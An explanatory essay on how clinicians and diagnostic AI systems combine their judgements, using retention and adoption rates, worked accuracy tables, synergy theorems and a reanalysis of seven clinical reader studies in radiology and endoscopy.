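# Ideal, Complementary and Conflict Scenarios for Clinicians Working with Medical AI

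## The three scenarios and how a team's errors are counted

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays, mammograms and heart traces, to assess skin lesions and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses from a written history. In most of these uses, the software and a clinician each form an answer, and the clinician makes the final decision. A clinician and an AI system that both judge a case, with one final decision between them, make up a human-machine team. Such a team sometimes performs better than either of its members, as people tend to assume it will, but quite often it performs somewhere between the two, and occasionally worse than both.

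Suppose a 78-year-old man comes to an emergency department with hip pain after a fall. The doctor sees no fracture on the X-ray, but the AI program marks a crack across the neck of the femur, just below the hip joint, with no shift in the bone. The doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan, which would show whether the hip is broken. Keeping to her reading would spare the man a needless scan if she is right, but send him home with a broken hip if she is wrong.

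Before she makes up her mind, any patient like him falls into one of four cells:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | Both right | Only the clinician right |
| Clinician wrong | Only the AI right | Neither right |

The question has only two answers and the partners gave different ones, so the case of the man with the sore hip belongs in one of the two mixed cells. Such a case is a disagreement. The doctor knows that she and the AI disagree, but not which of the two cells the case belongs in, and nobody can fill in the table until a scan, a biopsy or an expert panel has established the correct answer. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) likewise point out that every measure of team performance describes past cases and cannot show a decision-maker whom to believe about the next one.

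The table also requires the clinician's answer from before she saw the AI's. Researchers usually get this by asking for a diagnosis, showing the AI output, and then asking again. In a clinic where the AI's mark is on the image from the start, there is no first answer, so the table can't be filled in, even with good follow-up.

### Retention, adoption and the three scenarios

When the doctor and the AI are both right, they agree, and she has no reason to change her answer. They also agree when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, and she usually has no reason to change her answer then either, because nothing in the encounter warns her that it is wrong. This agreement on a wrong answer is called false confirmation.

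Two rates describe what happens in the remaining cases, where the clinician and the AI disagree. Among cases where only the clinician was right at first, the retention rate, r, is the share in which the final decision is right. The adoption rate, s, is the same share among cases where only the AI was right. Both rates appear in the research literature under other names. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure of how often people override wrong advice and how often they follow correct advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reprints the ratios, which match r and s term for term. "Relative self-reliance" is r, and "relative AI reliance" is s.

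If agreed answers stand, the team's accuracy is

$$P(\text{both right}) + r \times P(\text{only clinician right}) + s \times P(\text{only AI right})$$

The three scenarios are ranges of this sum.

- Ideal, or "1+1=2": the final decision is right whenever either partner alone was right, so the team fails only when both are wrong. In the formula, r and s are both 1.
- Complementary: the partners err on different cases, and enough right answers survive for the team to beat both of them, though some are lost.
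- Conflict: the partners disagree and the clinician cannot reliably tell who is right, so the team does no better than its better member and may do worse than both.

These working definitions are useful for sorting cases but are not an established standard. Disagreements occur in all three scenarios, which differ in how those disagreements end.

The slogan "1+1=2" means that no right answer is lost. It does not mean that accuracies add, since two partners at 80% would then reach 160%. An Ideal team may not even be more accurate than the doctor alone. If the AI were right on exactly the same patients as the doctor, the team would lose no right answers, and so meet the definition of Ideal, but would gain none either.

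*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) also describes three scenarios, but sorts them only by the team's result: worse than both partners, better than the human only, or better than both. Under the working definitions, a team that does worse than both or beats only the human counts as Conflict. A team that beats both is either Complementary or Ideal, depending on whether it lost any right answers.

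Donahue and colleagues give a numerical example in which a team can fall short for two reasons that a single accuracy figure mixes up. The clinician may trust the wrong partner, or the partners' strengths may differ too little. The example measures error as a "loss", where lower is better. Over two equally common kinds of patient, the human averages 0.75 and the algorithm 0.50. On the first kind, the human has a loss of 1.00 and the algorithm 0.35; on the second, the human has 0.50 and the algorithm 0.65. If the final decision gives the human 90% of the weight on the first kind, where she is worse than the algorithm, and 10% on the second, where she is better, the team's loss is 0.79, worse than either partner alone. If she instead gets 25% of the weight on the first kind and 75% on the second, the loss falls to 0.53, which is still slightly worse than the algorithm alone. To get below 0.50,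 Donahue and colleagues keep these better weights and make the partners more different, so that each is very good where the other is poor. The team's loss then falls to 0.45.

### Two partners at 80%

If a doctor and an AI system are each right in 80% of cases and their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the doctor gets wrong than on any others. Of 100 patients, both would be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8), only the doctor on 16, only the AI on another 16, and neither on 4.

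The Ideal team gets everything right except those 4, so it scores 96%, the highest these two partners can reach if agreed answers stand. A doctor who keeps 90% of her own right answers and adopts half of the AI's (r = 0.9, s = 0.5) gets 64 + 14.4 + 8 = 86.4%. This is Complementary because the team loses some right answers but still beats both members by more than six points. A doctor who often gives up her own right answers and seldom adopts the AI's (r = 0.5, s = 0.3) gets 64 + 8 + 4.8 = 76.8%, which is worse than either partner alone.

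The dividing line for two equally good partners is r + s = 1, because any habit that ignores which partner is right gives that sum and leaves the team at exactly 80%. A doctor who settles every disagreement with a coin toss keeps half of her own right answers and adopts half of the AI's, so r and s are both 0.5. If she instead sides with the AI seven times in ten, whatever the case looks like, s is 0.7 and r is 0.3. A sum above 1 means that she can tell, at least a little, who is right. For equal partners, the gain is the size of one mixed cell multiplied by (r + s − 1), so it depends on how often they differ and how well she can tell who is right.

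The same arithmetic for other pairs of partners gives quite different results. All figures are percentages.

| Clinician / AI | Both right | Only clinician | Only AI | Neither | Ideal ceiling | r = 0.9, s = 0.5 | r = 0.5, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 80, independent errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 86.4 | 76.8 |
| 80 / 80, overlapping errors | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
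| 70 / 90, independent errors | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 97 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| 90 / 70, independent errors | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 97 | 90.8 | 78.6 |

### When both partners miss the same patients

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the same case can be hard for both the doctor and the software, such as a faint fracture line or a tumour behind dense tissue. In the row with overlapping errors, each partner is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong in 10% of cases, compared with 4% under independence. This lowers the ceiling from 96% to 90%, and better handling of disagreements can't recover those six points because the partners agree in those cases. The overlap also raises the accuracy of a team that handles disagreements badly, from 76.8% to 78.0%, because the doctor has fewer chances to reject a right answer.

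A study of breast cancer survivors gives a table of this kind from real mammograms. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women who developed a cancer in the other breast, and compares what radiologists found on the mammogram with what an AI detection program found on its own:

| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 205 | 38 |
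| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 |

The radiologists found 53.5% of the 454 cancers and the AI found 59.7%. A team that kept every finding from either would have found 309, or 68%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 85 cancers, and the team could have found 81%. In fact, both missed 145. Ultrasound, MRI and other examinations detected those tumours, which suggests that many of them were barely visible on a mammogram. Another reader of the same images, human or machine, would probably not have helped much. All 454 women had cancer, so the table covers sensitivity but not false alarms.

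Results for hip fractures like the one in the opening example can look far better. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnosis of non-displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity* reports what would happen if a definite positive reading from either the radiologist or the AI counted as a fracture. Of 197 fractures, the two readers together missed two, or 1%. For these patients the rule comes very close to the Ideal scenario, because it adopts every correct finding from either side. But in the 197 people who had no fracture, the same rule settles every disagreement in favour of the false alarm, so both r and s are zero, the worst possible result. An overall accuracy figure will hide this kind of difference unless the researchers report the two groups separately.

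How much the overlap in errors matters in general is unsettled. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that it is decisive, because hospitals adopt language models as a redundant check on the clinician, and a redundant check improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates a limit for teams that settle disagreements by going with the more confident partner. If both partners are 80% accurate, the team can beat both only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. The limit is lower for more accurate partners and approaches zero for nearly perfect ones. The paper gives the example of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate. If they trained at the same institution and share its habits, with an error correlation around 0.80, no way of weighing their confidence is likely to make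 the team more accurate than either radiologist alone. With a correlation of 0.40, the team could be more accurate.

Under the formula, a team that sorts disagreements perfectly gains something from any mixed cell, however small, but confidence sorts them poorly when errors overlap heavily. The remaining disagreements then tend to be cases where neither partner has much evidence, so neither partner's confidence is much of a guide to who is right. Overlap therefore lowers the ceiling and also makes r and s harder to raise.

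It is harder to benefit from an AI's advice without knowing how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a decision-maker who believes that the AI's predictions carry some signal but does not know how much. If her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, a small adjustment towards the AI is guaranteed to help. If they tend to go in the same direction, this is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough, or her own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. If she knew the AI's quality exactly, she could benefit from any new information it provided, even when their errors were similar. Byun and Wilder then compared human and language-model errors on real forecasting and social-science questions and found that they tended to go in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have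 missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. None of this data is clinical, so it is weak evidence about doctors, but it does suggest that independent errors are a poor default assumption.

### When one partner is much better

The rows for unequal partners in the table of worked examples describe what may be the more common case as AI systems improve. Suppose a clinician is 70% accurate, an AI is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. In every 100 patients, only the clinician is right on 7 and only the AI is right on 27. The team beats the AI if it gets more of those 7 patients right than it gets wrong among the 27, counting patients rather than percentages. Even if the team gets all 7 right (r = 1), it must get more than 20 of the 27 right, so s must exceed about 74%. If it gets only half of the 7 right (r = 0.5), s must exceed 87%.

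Those numbers are hard to reach. A clinician with r = 0.9 and s = 0.5 clearly has some ability to tell good advice from bad, and she would form a Complementary team with an AI as accurate as she is. Here, her accuracy with the AI's help is 82.8%, seven points below the AI's own. This counts as Conflict under the test used for the three scenarios, even though her accuracy is much higher than the 70% she would have reached alone.

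Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish synergy, where the team performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone, from human augmentation, where it performs better than the human alone. The team at 82.8% has augmentation without synergy. Which of the two matters depends on what the hospital could do instead. If law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI decide by itself, the realistic alternative is the unaided clinician, and a gain of nearly 13 points is a good result. If the AI could decide alone, involving the clinician means that seven fewer patients in every hundred get a correct answer. Conflict is defined by comparison with the better partner, so calling a team by that name does not mean that the clinician should switch the software off.

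*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes an example of this pattern, a study of radiologists reading knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80% and the team 77%. When only the radiologist had been right, the team kept the right answer in 202 of 223 readings, so r was 0.91. When only the AI had been right, the radiologist adopted its answer in 46 of 284, so s was 0.16. The radiologists rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but they also gained little from the AI's correct answers. Their r and s add up to about 1.07, barely above the 1 they would get by always keeping their own answers.

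The average across the wider literature is similar. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks both inside and outside medicine. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap in units of the spread between participants. Teams beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23. They beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

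They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team was 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and the team was 90% accurate, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

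That may well be right, but the formula shows that part of the pattern would appear anyway. In the two unequal rows of the table, the clinician with r = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 82.8% when she is the weaker partner, well under the better member's 90%, and 90.8% when she is the stronger one, just over it. People who lean towards their own answers do little harm to accuracy when their answers are the better ones. To separate this effect from a real difference in judgement, researchers would have to report r and s, because three overall accuracies are not enough to work them out.

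*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment comparing workers helped by GPT-4o, a strong language model when it came out in 2024, with workers helped by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers behaved almost identically in both groups. With the weak model, the team was near the threshold for outperforming both the worker alone and the AI alone, but the strong model alone outperformed its team. In a simulation, adjusting trust to each model's quality raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with the strong model and almost nothing with the weak one. A team can therefore leave the Complementary scenario if its AI improves while its workers keep the same habits, even though the workers have become no worse at the task.

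Habits can change, though, so the pooled average may understate how well teams can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included feedback on whether participants' answers were correct. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results leaned towards synergy where participants got feedback (0.12, against −0.17 without it), but both figures have wide uncertainty. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so these are correlations. Clinicians often learn the truth about a case late or never, so a hospital cannot count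 on experience alone to raise r and s.

### The eight outcomes and their names

The final decision can be right or wrong in each of the four cells, which gives eight outcomes. Two groups of researchers have named all eight, using very different terms.

Campagner and colleagues call them reliance patterns and name them by what the clinician did with the AI's answer. When she and the AI disagreed, "over-reliance" means that she switched to the AI's answer, and "self-reliance" that she kept her own. When they agreed, "reliance" means that she stayed with the shared answer, and "under-reliance" that she went against it. The researchers add "beneficial" if the final decision was right and "detrimental" if it was wrong. This makes some names odd, since a doctor who sensibly accepts a correction shows "beneficial over-reliance" without having relied on the AI too much.

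The other set of names comes from a 2024 exchange in *Nature Communications* about a study of AI support in diagnosing melanoma. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler named three errors: false confirmation, false conflict and true conflict. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), responding on behalf of the study in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, restated these, added a fourth, the true confirmation error, and named the four good outcomes. "True" and "false" refer to whether the AI was right, and "confirmation" and "conflict" to whether it agreed with the doctor's first diagnosis. So a false conflict error is a case where the AI wrongly disagreed with the doctor and the doctor accepted its diagnosis.

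| Clinician at first | AI | Final decision | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Name in the melanoma exchange | Effect on the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | True confirmation (correct) | Agreed answer stands |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | True confirmation error | Outside r and s |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | False conflict (correct) | Raises r |
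| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | False conflict error | Lowers r |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | True conflict (correct) | Raises s |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | True conflict error | Lowers s |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | False confirmation (correct) | Outside r and s |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | False confirmation error | Agreed answer stands |

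In the melanoma vocabulary, a "conflict" is a single disagreement, whereas the Conflict scenario describes how a team performs over many cases. A team in the Ideal scenario can therefore have many true and false conflicts, as long as it reaches the right decision in each one.

Low retention and low adoption correspond to two familiar faults of judgement, automation bias and automation neglect. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice against the evidence or one's own correct judgement, which produces false conflict errors and lowers r. Automation neglect is giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, which produces true conflict errors and lowers s. Campagner and colleagues link true conflict errors to what they call self-anchoring bias. A single case seldom proves either fault, because a doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong may have had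 good reasons. Only the rates over many cases show a tendency.

Wies and colleagues rightly insist on counting good outcomes as well as errors. A number of errors means little without the number of chances to make them, and calculating either r or s requires counts of both good and bad outcomes. But they wrongly describe the doctors' and the AI's correctness as independent, on the grounds that the doctors gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. Working separately does not make errors independent. In their own counts, both were wrong in about 10% of readings, where independence would give under 7%.

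Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with an AI prediction and an explanation of it. Over 200 assessments, accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The physicians adopted correct AI suggestions 74.5% of the time, but the specialists also adopted incorrect ones 72.2% of the time and the others 63.6%. If these percentages refer only to disagreements with the AI, s was about 0.75, while r was about 0.28 for the specialists and 0.36 for the rest. The knee radiologists did the opposite, keeping almost all their own judgments and adopting almost none of the AI's. In both studies, however, r and s add up to only slightly more than 1. Both sets of clinicians improved a little on their unaided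 accuracy but showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

The formula leaves out the two outcomes in which the clinician goes against an answer that she and the AI share. This omission is usually harmless, but not always. In the example of two independent partners at 80%, both are right for 64 patients, so a doctor who abandons just 5% of those agreed answers loses 3.2 points, half of what she had gained at r = 0.9 and s = 0.5. This happened in the melanoma study, where true confirmation errors made up just under 4% of the readings. A team can exceed the Ideal ceiling only through the opposite outcome, in which both partners are wrong but the final decision is right. This can happen when the AI's answer prompts a second look, or when the clinician considers information that neither partner used the first time.

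The four-cell table fits even less well when a question has more than two possible answers. The hip is either broken or not, but chest pain may have any of a dozen causes, so the doctor and the AI can disagree while both are wrong. The neither cell then contains some disagreements, which at least give the doctor a reason to look again. Ferrario and colleagues note that on such questions the team may settle on an answer that neither partner proposed at the start. For example, the doctor might suspect a pulled muscle while the AI lists heartburn, and their disagreement might lead her to order the test that finds a clot in the lung. The four-cell table would have counted that patient as lost.

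## Seven clinical studies and the conditions for beating both partners

When a doctor and an AI system give different answers to a yes-or-no question, the doctor can override the AI by keeping her own answer or switch to the AI's. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team beats both partners if its overrides and its switches are each right more often than wrong, provided the doctor doesn't change answers the AI agrees with. They also check this in seven clinical studies, including the knee MRI readings described above. Only three of the seven teams beat both partners.

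### Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction

Campagner and colleagues write X for the truth about the patient, H for the clinician's first answer, A for the AI's answer and F for the final decision. They also give each case a three-digit code for the clinician, the AI and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Disagreements can have four codes:

| Code | What happened |
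|---|---|
| 101 | The clinician rightly overrode the AI |
| 010 | The clinician wrongly overrode the AI |
| 011 | The clinician rightly switched to the AI's answer |
| 100 | The clinician wrongly switched to the AI's answer |

Human Correction means that overrides are right more often than wrong:

$$\Pr(A \neq X \mid F = H \neq A) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$$

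Algorithmic Correction is the same condition for switches:

$$\Pr(H \neq X \mid F = A \neq H) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \Pr(011) > \Pr(100)$$

Human Correction holds when r × P(only clinician right) is larger than (1 − s) × P(only AI right), where r is the retention rate and s is the adoption rate. The name is a little misleading, because a doctor who never gives up a right answer can still fail this condition by keeping too many wrong ones.

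The idea of a "broken leg" case comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s. A formula may predict quite well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In medicine, a "broken leg" case is one where the clinician rightly sees that the algorithm is wrong. Synergy requires that such cases exist and that clinicians correctly spot them more often than they wrongly think they have found one. Human Correction measures the second condition.

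Campagner and colleagues begin with a "default setting" in which each partner is right for more than half of the sick patients and more than half of the healthy ones, though not for all of them. The partners' answers are also conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the clinician's answer gives no clue to the AI's. These assumptions guarantee only that, if the team keeps any answer both partners give, it will be right in more than a quarter of cases, because each partner is right more than half the time. The independence assumption also looks doubtful in the studies. In one endoscopy task, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 10% of readings, where independent errors would give about 4%. But the main theorem doesn't need independence.

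### When synergy must, can and cannot arise

Theorem 1 covers teams that satisfy "Agreement", meaning that whenever the human and the algorithm give the same answer, the team gives that answer too. Such a team achieves synergy if and only if it has both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction.

The proof is a subtraction. The team's accuracy is the sum of all codes that end in 1, and the AI's accuracy is the sum of all codes with 1 in the middle. Most terms cancel, which leaves

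$$\Pr(F = X) - \Pr(A = X) = \Pr(101) - \Pr(010) + \Pr(001) - \Pr(110)$$

The same subtraction for the clinician gives

$$\Pr(F = X) - \Pr(H = X) = \Pr(011) - \Pr(100) + \Pr(001) - \Pr(110)$$

Under Agreement, the team never abandons an answer that the clinician and the AI share, so the last two terms in each line are zero. The team then beats the AI exactly when it has Human Correction, and beats the clinician exactly when it has Algorithmic Correction.

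Clinicians sometimes abandon shared answers, and the full equations cover those cases too. Theorem 4, which holds for any team, follows from requiring both differences to be positive. If clinicians abandon wrong shared answers at least as often as right ones, the two corrections are still enough for synergy (Theorem 2), but a team can then also achieve synergy without them.

When one partner is more accurate than the other, a team that satisfies Agreement needs only one of the two correction conditions to beat both. If the AI is more accurate, a team that beats it also beats the clinician, so only Human Correction matters. If the clinician is more accurate, only Algorithmic Correction matters.

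Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice more often than not, so that r and s are both above one half. This doesn't guarantee synergy. For the 70% clinician and 90% AI in the earlier example, even r = 0.9 and s = 0.6 give only 85.5% accuracy, which is below the AI's own. Theorem 3 lists eight extra conditions, any one of which would guarantee synergy when added to appropriate reliance (again, if clinicians abandon wrong shared answers at least as often as right ones). One of them is that wrong overrides and wrong switches are equally common.

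Other theorems show when synergy is impossible. Donahue and colleagues assume that for each kind of patient, the team's average error is between the human's and the algorithm's. Under that assumption, the team cannot beat both partners if one is at least as good as the other for every kind of patient, or if the human gives the algorithm the same weight every time. Synergy is still possible when the partners' weaknesses overlap. In one example, both do worse on the same kind of patient, but the team beats both because the human's error varies far more than the algorithm's.

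In their model, a team that beats both partners must leave at least one kind of patient no better off than with the unaided human. If every kind of patient did better with the team, the algorithm would have to be the better partner for every kind, and the team could not beat both. In their example, the average error falls from 1.15 to 0.44 for one kind of patient but rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the other.

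*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an AI can be too good for the pair to beat both partners. In its model, people misuse advice to some extent, so a very strong AI does better alone, and a weak one can make people's decisions worse if it mostly repeats what they already know. The pair can beat both partners only when the AI's strength is between these extremes, and that range shrinks as the partners' information overlaps more.

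### Why fixed rules come without a guarantee

A hospital might try to replace this judgement with a fixed rule. Always following the same partner, whether the AI or the clinician, can't beat that partner. Campagner and colleagues also consider diagnosing disease only when both partners do, or whenever either does.

Suppose the clinician and the AI each catch 80% of sick patients and clear 80% of healthy ones, with independent errors. If the team diagnoses disease only when both agree on it, it clears 96% of healthy patients but catches only 64% of sick ones. When one patient in ten is sick, the team's accuracy is 92.8%, well above the 80% of either partner alone. But calling every patient healthy would score 90%, and the team misses 36% of sick patients, compared with 20% for either partner alone. The team's accuracy falls to 80% when half the patients are sick and to 67.2% when nine in ten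 are. If the team instead diagnoses disease when either partner does, the order reverses, and its accuracy rises from 67.2% to 80% to 92.8% as disease becomes more common.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every rule of this general type has a similar weakness. In their setting, both partners give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the patients to whom a partner gives a 70% chance of a fracture, 70% have one. The rule uses only the two probabilities and must turn them into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or going with the more confident partner. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner, it does worse than the weaker one in some situations. For any other rule, they find probabilities at which it departs from each partner in turn, then construct a population of patients where those departures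 are mistakes.

Campagner and colleagues cite this theorem as showing that synergy is "generally impossible" for uniform rules. That overstates the theorem, which shows only that no uniform rule is guaranteed to beat both partners. The both-must-agree rule does beat both when disease is rare. A hospital can use such a rule safely if it knows enough about its own patients and how the partners' errors are related, but it can't assume that a rule from a textbook will work.

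Even when an AI's high confidence is accurate overall, the AI can be wrong in most of the cases where a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 95% chance of showing a fracture, and 950 of them do. If a good doctor disagrees on 60 of the 1,000, and 50 of those 60 show no fracture, then the AI is right on only 10 of the disputed images.

The exception is when one partner is certain the other is wrong. Peng and colleagues note that one partner can safely make all the decisions by default while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In this safest form of the broken-leg case, a doctor who can see that the AI has marked a fold of skin instead of a fracture doesn't need to know how often she and the AI usually disagree.

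### Results of the seven studies

The table shows accuracy in the seven studies, along with the shares of overrides and of switches that were right, calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues publish. Human Correction holds when more than 50% of overrides were right, and Algorithmic Correction holds when more than 50% of switches were right. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clinician | AI | Team | Overrides right | Switches right | Scenario |
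|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 46 | 69 | Conflict |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 | Conflict |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 83 | 88 | Complementary |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 39 | 83 | Conflict |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 49 | 75 | Conflict |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 59 | 55 | Complementary |
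| Colonoscopy: type of growth | 77 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 60 | Complementary |

No team was Ideal. The spinal X-ray team came closest, with 88% against a ceiling of 95%, and its counts illustrate Theorem 4. Across 288 readings, the orthopaedists made 45 right overrides and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 36 over the AI. They also made 38 right switches and 5 wrong ones, a net gain of 33 over their own first answers. But they abandoned 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones that they shared with the AI, a net loss of 6. The team therefore got 30 more readings right than the AI and 27 more than the unaided orthopaedists.

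In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians working with the AI beat clinicians alone by only 1.6 percentage points, or 70 of 4,336 readings. Switches made when the clinician and the AI disagreed account for 33 of the 70. The other 37, more than half of the gain, came from clinicians changing their minds on cases where the AI had agreed with them.

The colonoscopy result is harder to interpret. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify growths in 504 videos as adenomas, which can turn into cancer, or something else. Campagner and colleagues say that clinicians in all seven studies gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. In this study, however, the endoscopists watched each video first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later,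 with it. Some of them would have changed their answers anyway, so the apparent overrides and switches include ordinary inconsistency.

The synergy also depends on how one scores the AI. The 73% counts every case where the endoscopists found its output uncertain, or did not notice it, as an error. Leaving those cases out raises the AI to 85%, above the team's 80%, although a fair comparison would need the team's accuracy on the same cases. The endoscopists gave a wrong final answer in 424 cases where the AI was right. To beat the AI on the cases where it gave a definite answer, they would have to be right on more than 424 of the roughly 1,370 it got definitely wrong. The published counts don't show whether they were, because they don't separate those cases from the uncertain ones. When an automated method read the AI's output instead of the endoscopists, with uncertain cases still counted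 as errors, the AI scored 79%, about one point below the team.

All four Conflict teams were more accurate than the clinicians alone, by 1 to 7 points, so they achieved augmentation. The inflammatory lesion team almost achieved synergy too. It overrode the AI correctly 336 times and wrongly 350 times, and was half a point less accurate than the AI.

### The dominance trap

Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies. Human Correction failed in all four Conflict studies, and in each of them the AI was the stronger partner. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can suppress clinicians' involvement, so that they rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes.

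Their counts do not fit that explanation very well:

| Task | r | s | Right AI answers overridden | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.91 | 0.16 | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.86 | 0.41 | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 0.85 | 0.37 | 649 | 75 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 0.85 | 0.34 | 350 | 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9 | 5 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 0.78 | 0.34 | 345 | 141 |
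| Colonoscopy: type of growth | 0.64 | 0.77 | 251 | 540 |

In the four Conflict studies, clinicians kept at least 85% of their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them. They overrode correct AI answers about six to eleven times as often as they followed wrong ones. This looks like automation neglect rather than over-reliance. Human Correction failed because clinicians overrode the AI too often.

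Clinicians in the ulcerative colitis task kept fewer of their own right answers than those in the inflammatory lesion task, and adopted about the same share of the AI's right answers. They handled disagreements slightly worse, yet their team beat both partners, while the inflammatory lesion team did not. The difference is that the colitis clinicians were more accurate than their AI to begin with. As with the workers helped by GPT-4o, a team can fall short of its AI just because the AI is better. The trap does appear as a pattern in the results, but these studies give little reason to think that a strong AI made anyone less vigilant.

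To keep clinicians thinking for themselves, Campagner and colleagues suggest "cognitive friction", such as making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But the four teams that fell short had already worked that way. In two of those studies, other readings began with the AI's answer on the screen. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for these readings, 84% on the knee scans and 82% on the heart traces, both higher than the results for the AI and for the unaided clinicians.

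I would not conclude from this that showing the AI's answer first is generally better.

The ECG readers who saw the AI's answer first were a separate group, and nobody recorded their answers without it. When readers in the other group answered before seeing the AI's answer, both reader and AI were wrong in 20% of readings, so a perfect choice between their answers would have been right 80% of the time. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored higher, at 82%. Either those readers were better from the start, or seeing a diagnosis early helped some of them find an answer that neither they nor the AI would have reached alone.

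The knee study has a different problem, which is that its two published accounts do not quite match. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, split the same experiment by whether the AI also showed a heat map of the regions behind its diagnosis. Radiologists who answered first reached 84–85% without the map, which beats the AI, but only 73–80% with it. The map made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. These figures average about 81%, but the later paper gives 77%. On the earlier figures, the knee team without heat maps would count as Complementary.

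### How far the results can be trusted

The number of readings makes these studies look larger than they are. Sixteen orthopaedists each read 18 spinal X-rays, and the AI's 78% accuracy means that it was wrong on four of them. (Campagner and colleagues give 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, but only the figures in *Five Degrees of Separation* produce 288 readings.) The evidence that orthopaedists can catch this AI's mistakes therefore comes from four X-rays. The AI was wrong on six cases in the ECG study and on about five or six videos in each of the three 30-video endoscopy tasks. With so few errors, a different set that was easier or harder to spot could move a team from one scenario to another. The researchers also recruited clinicians through personal contacts, and many of the endoscopy participants did not finish.

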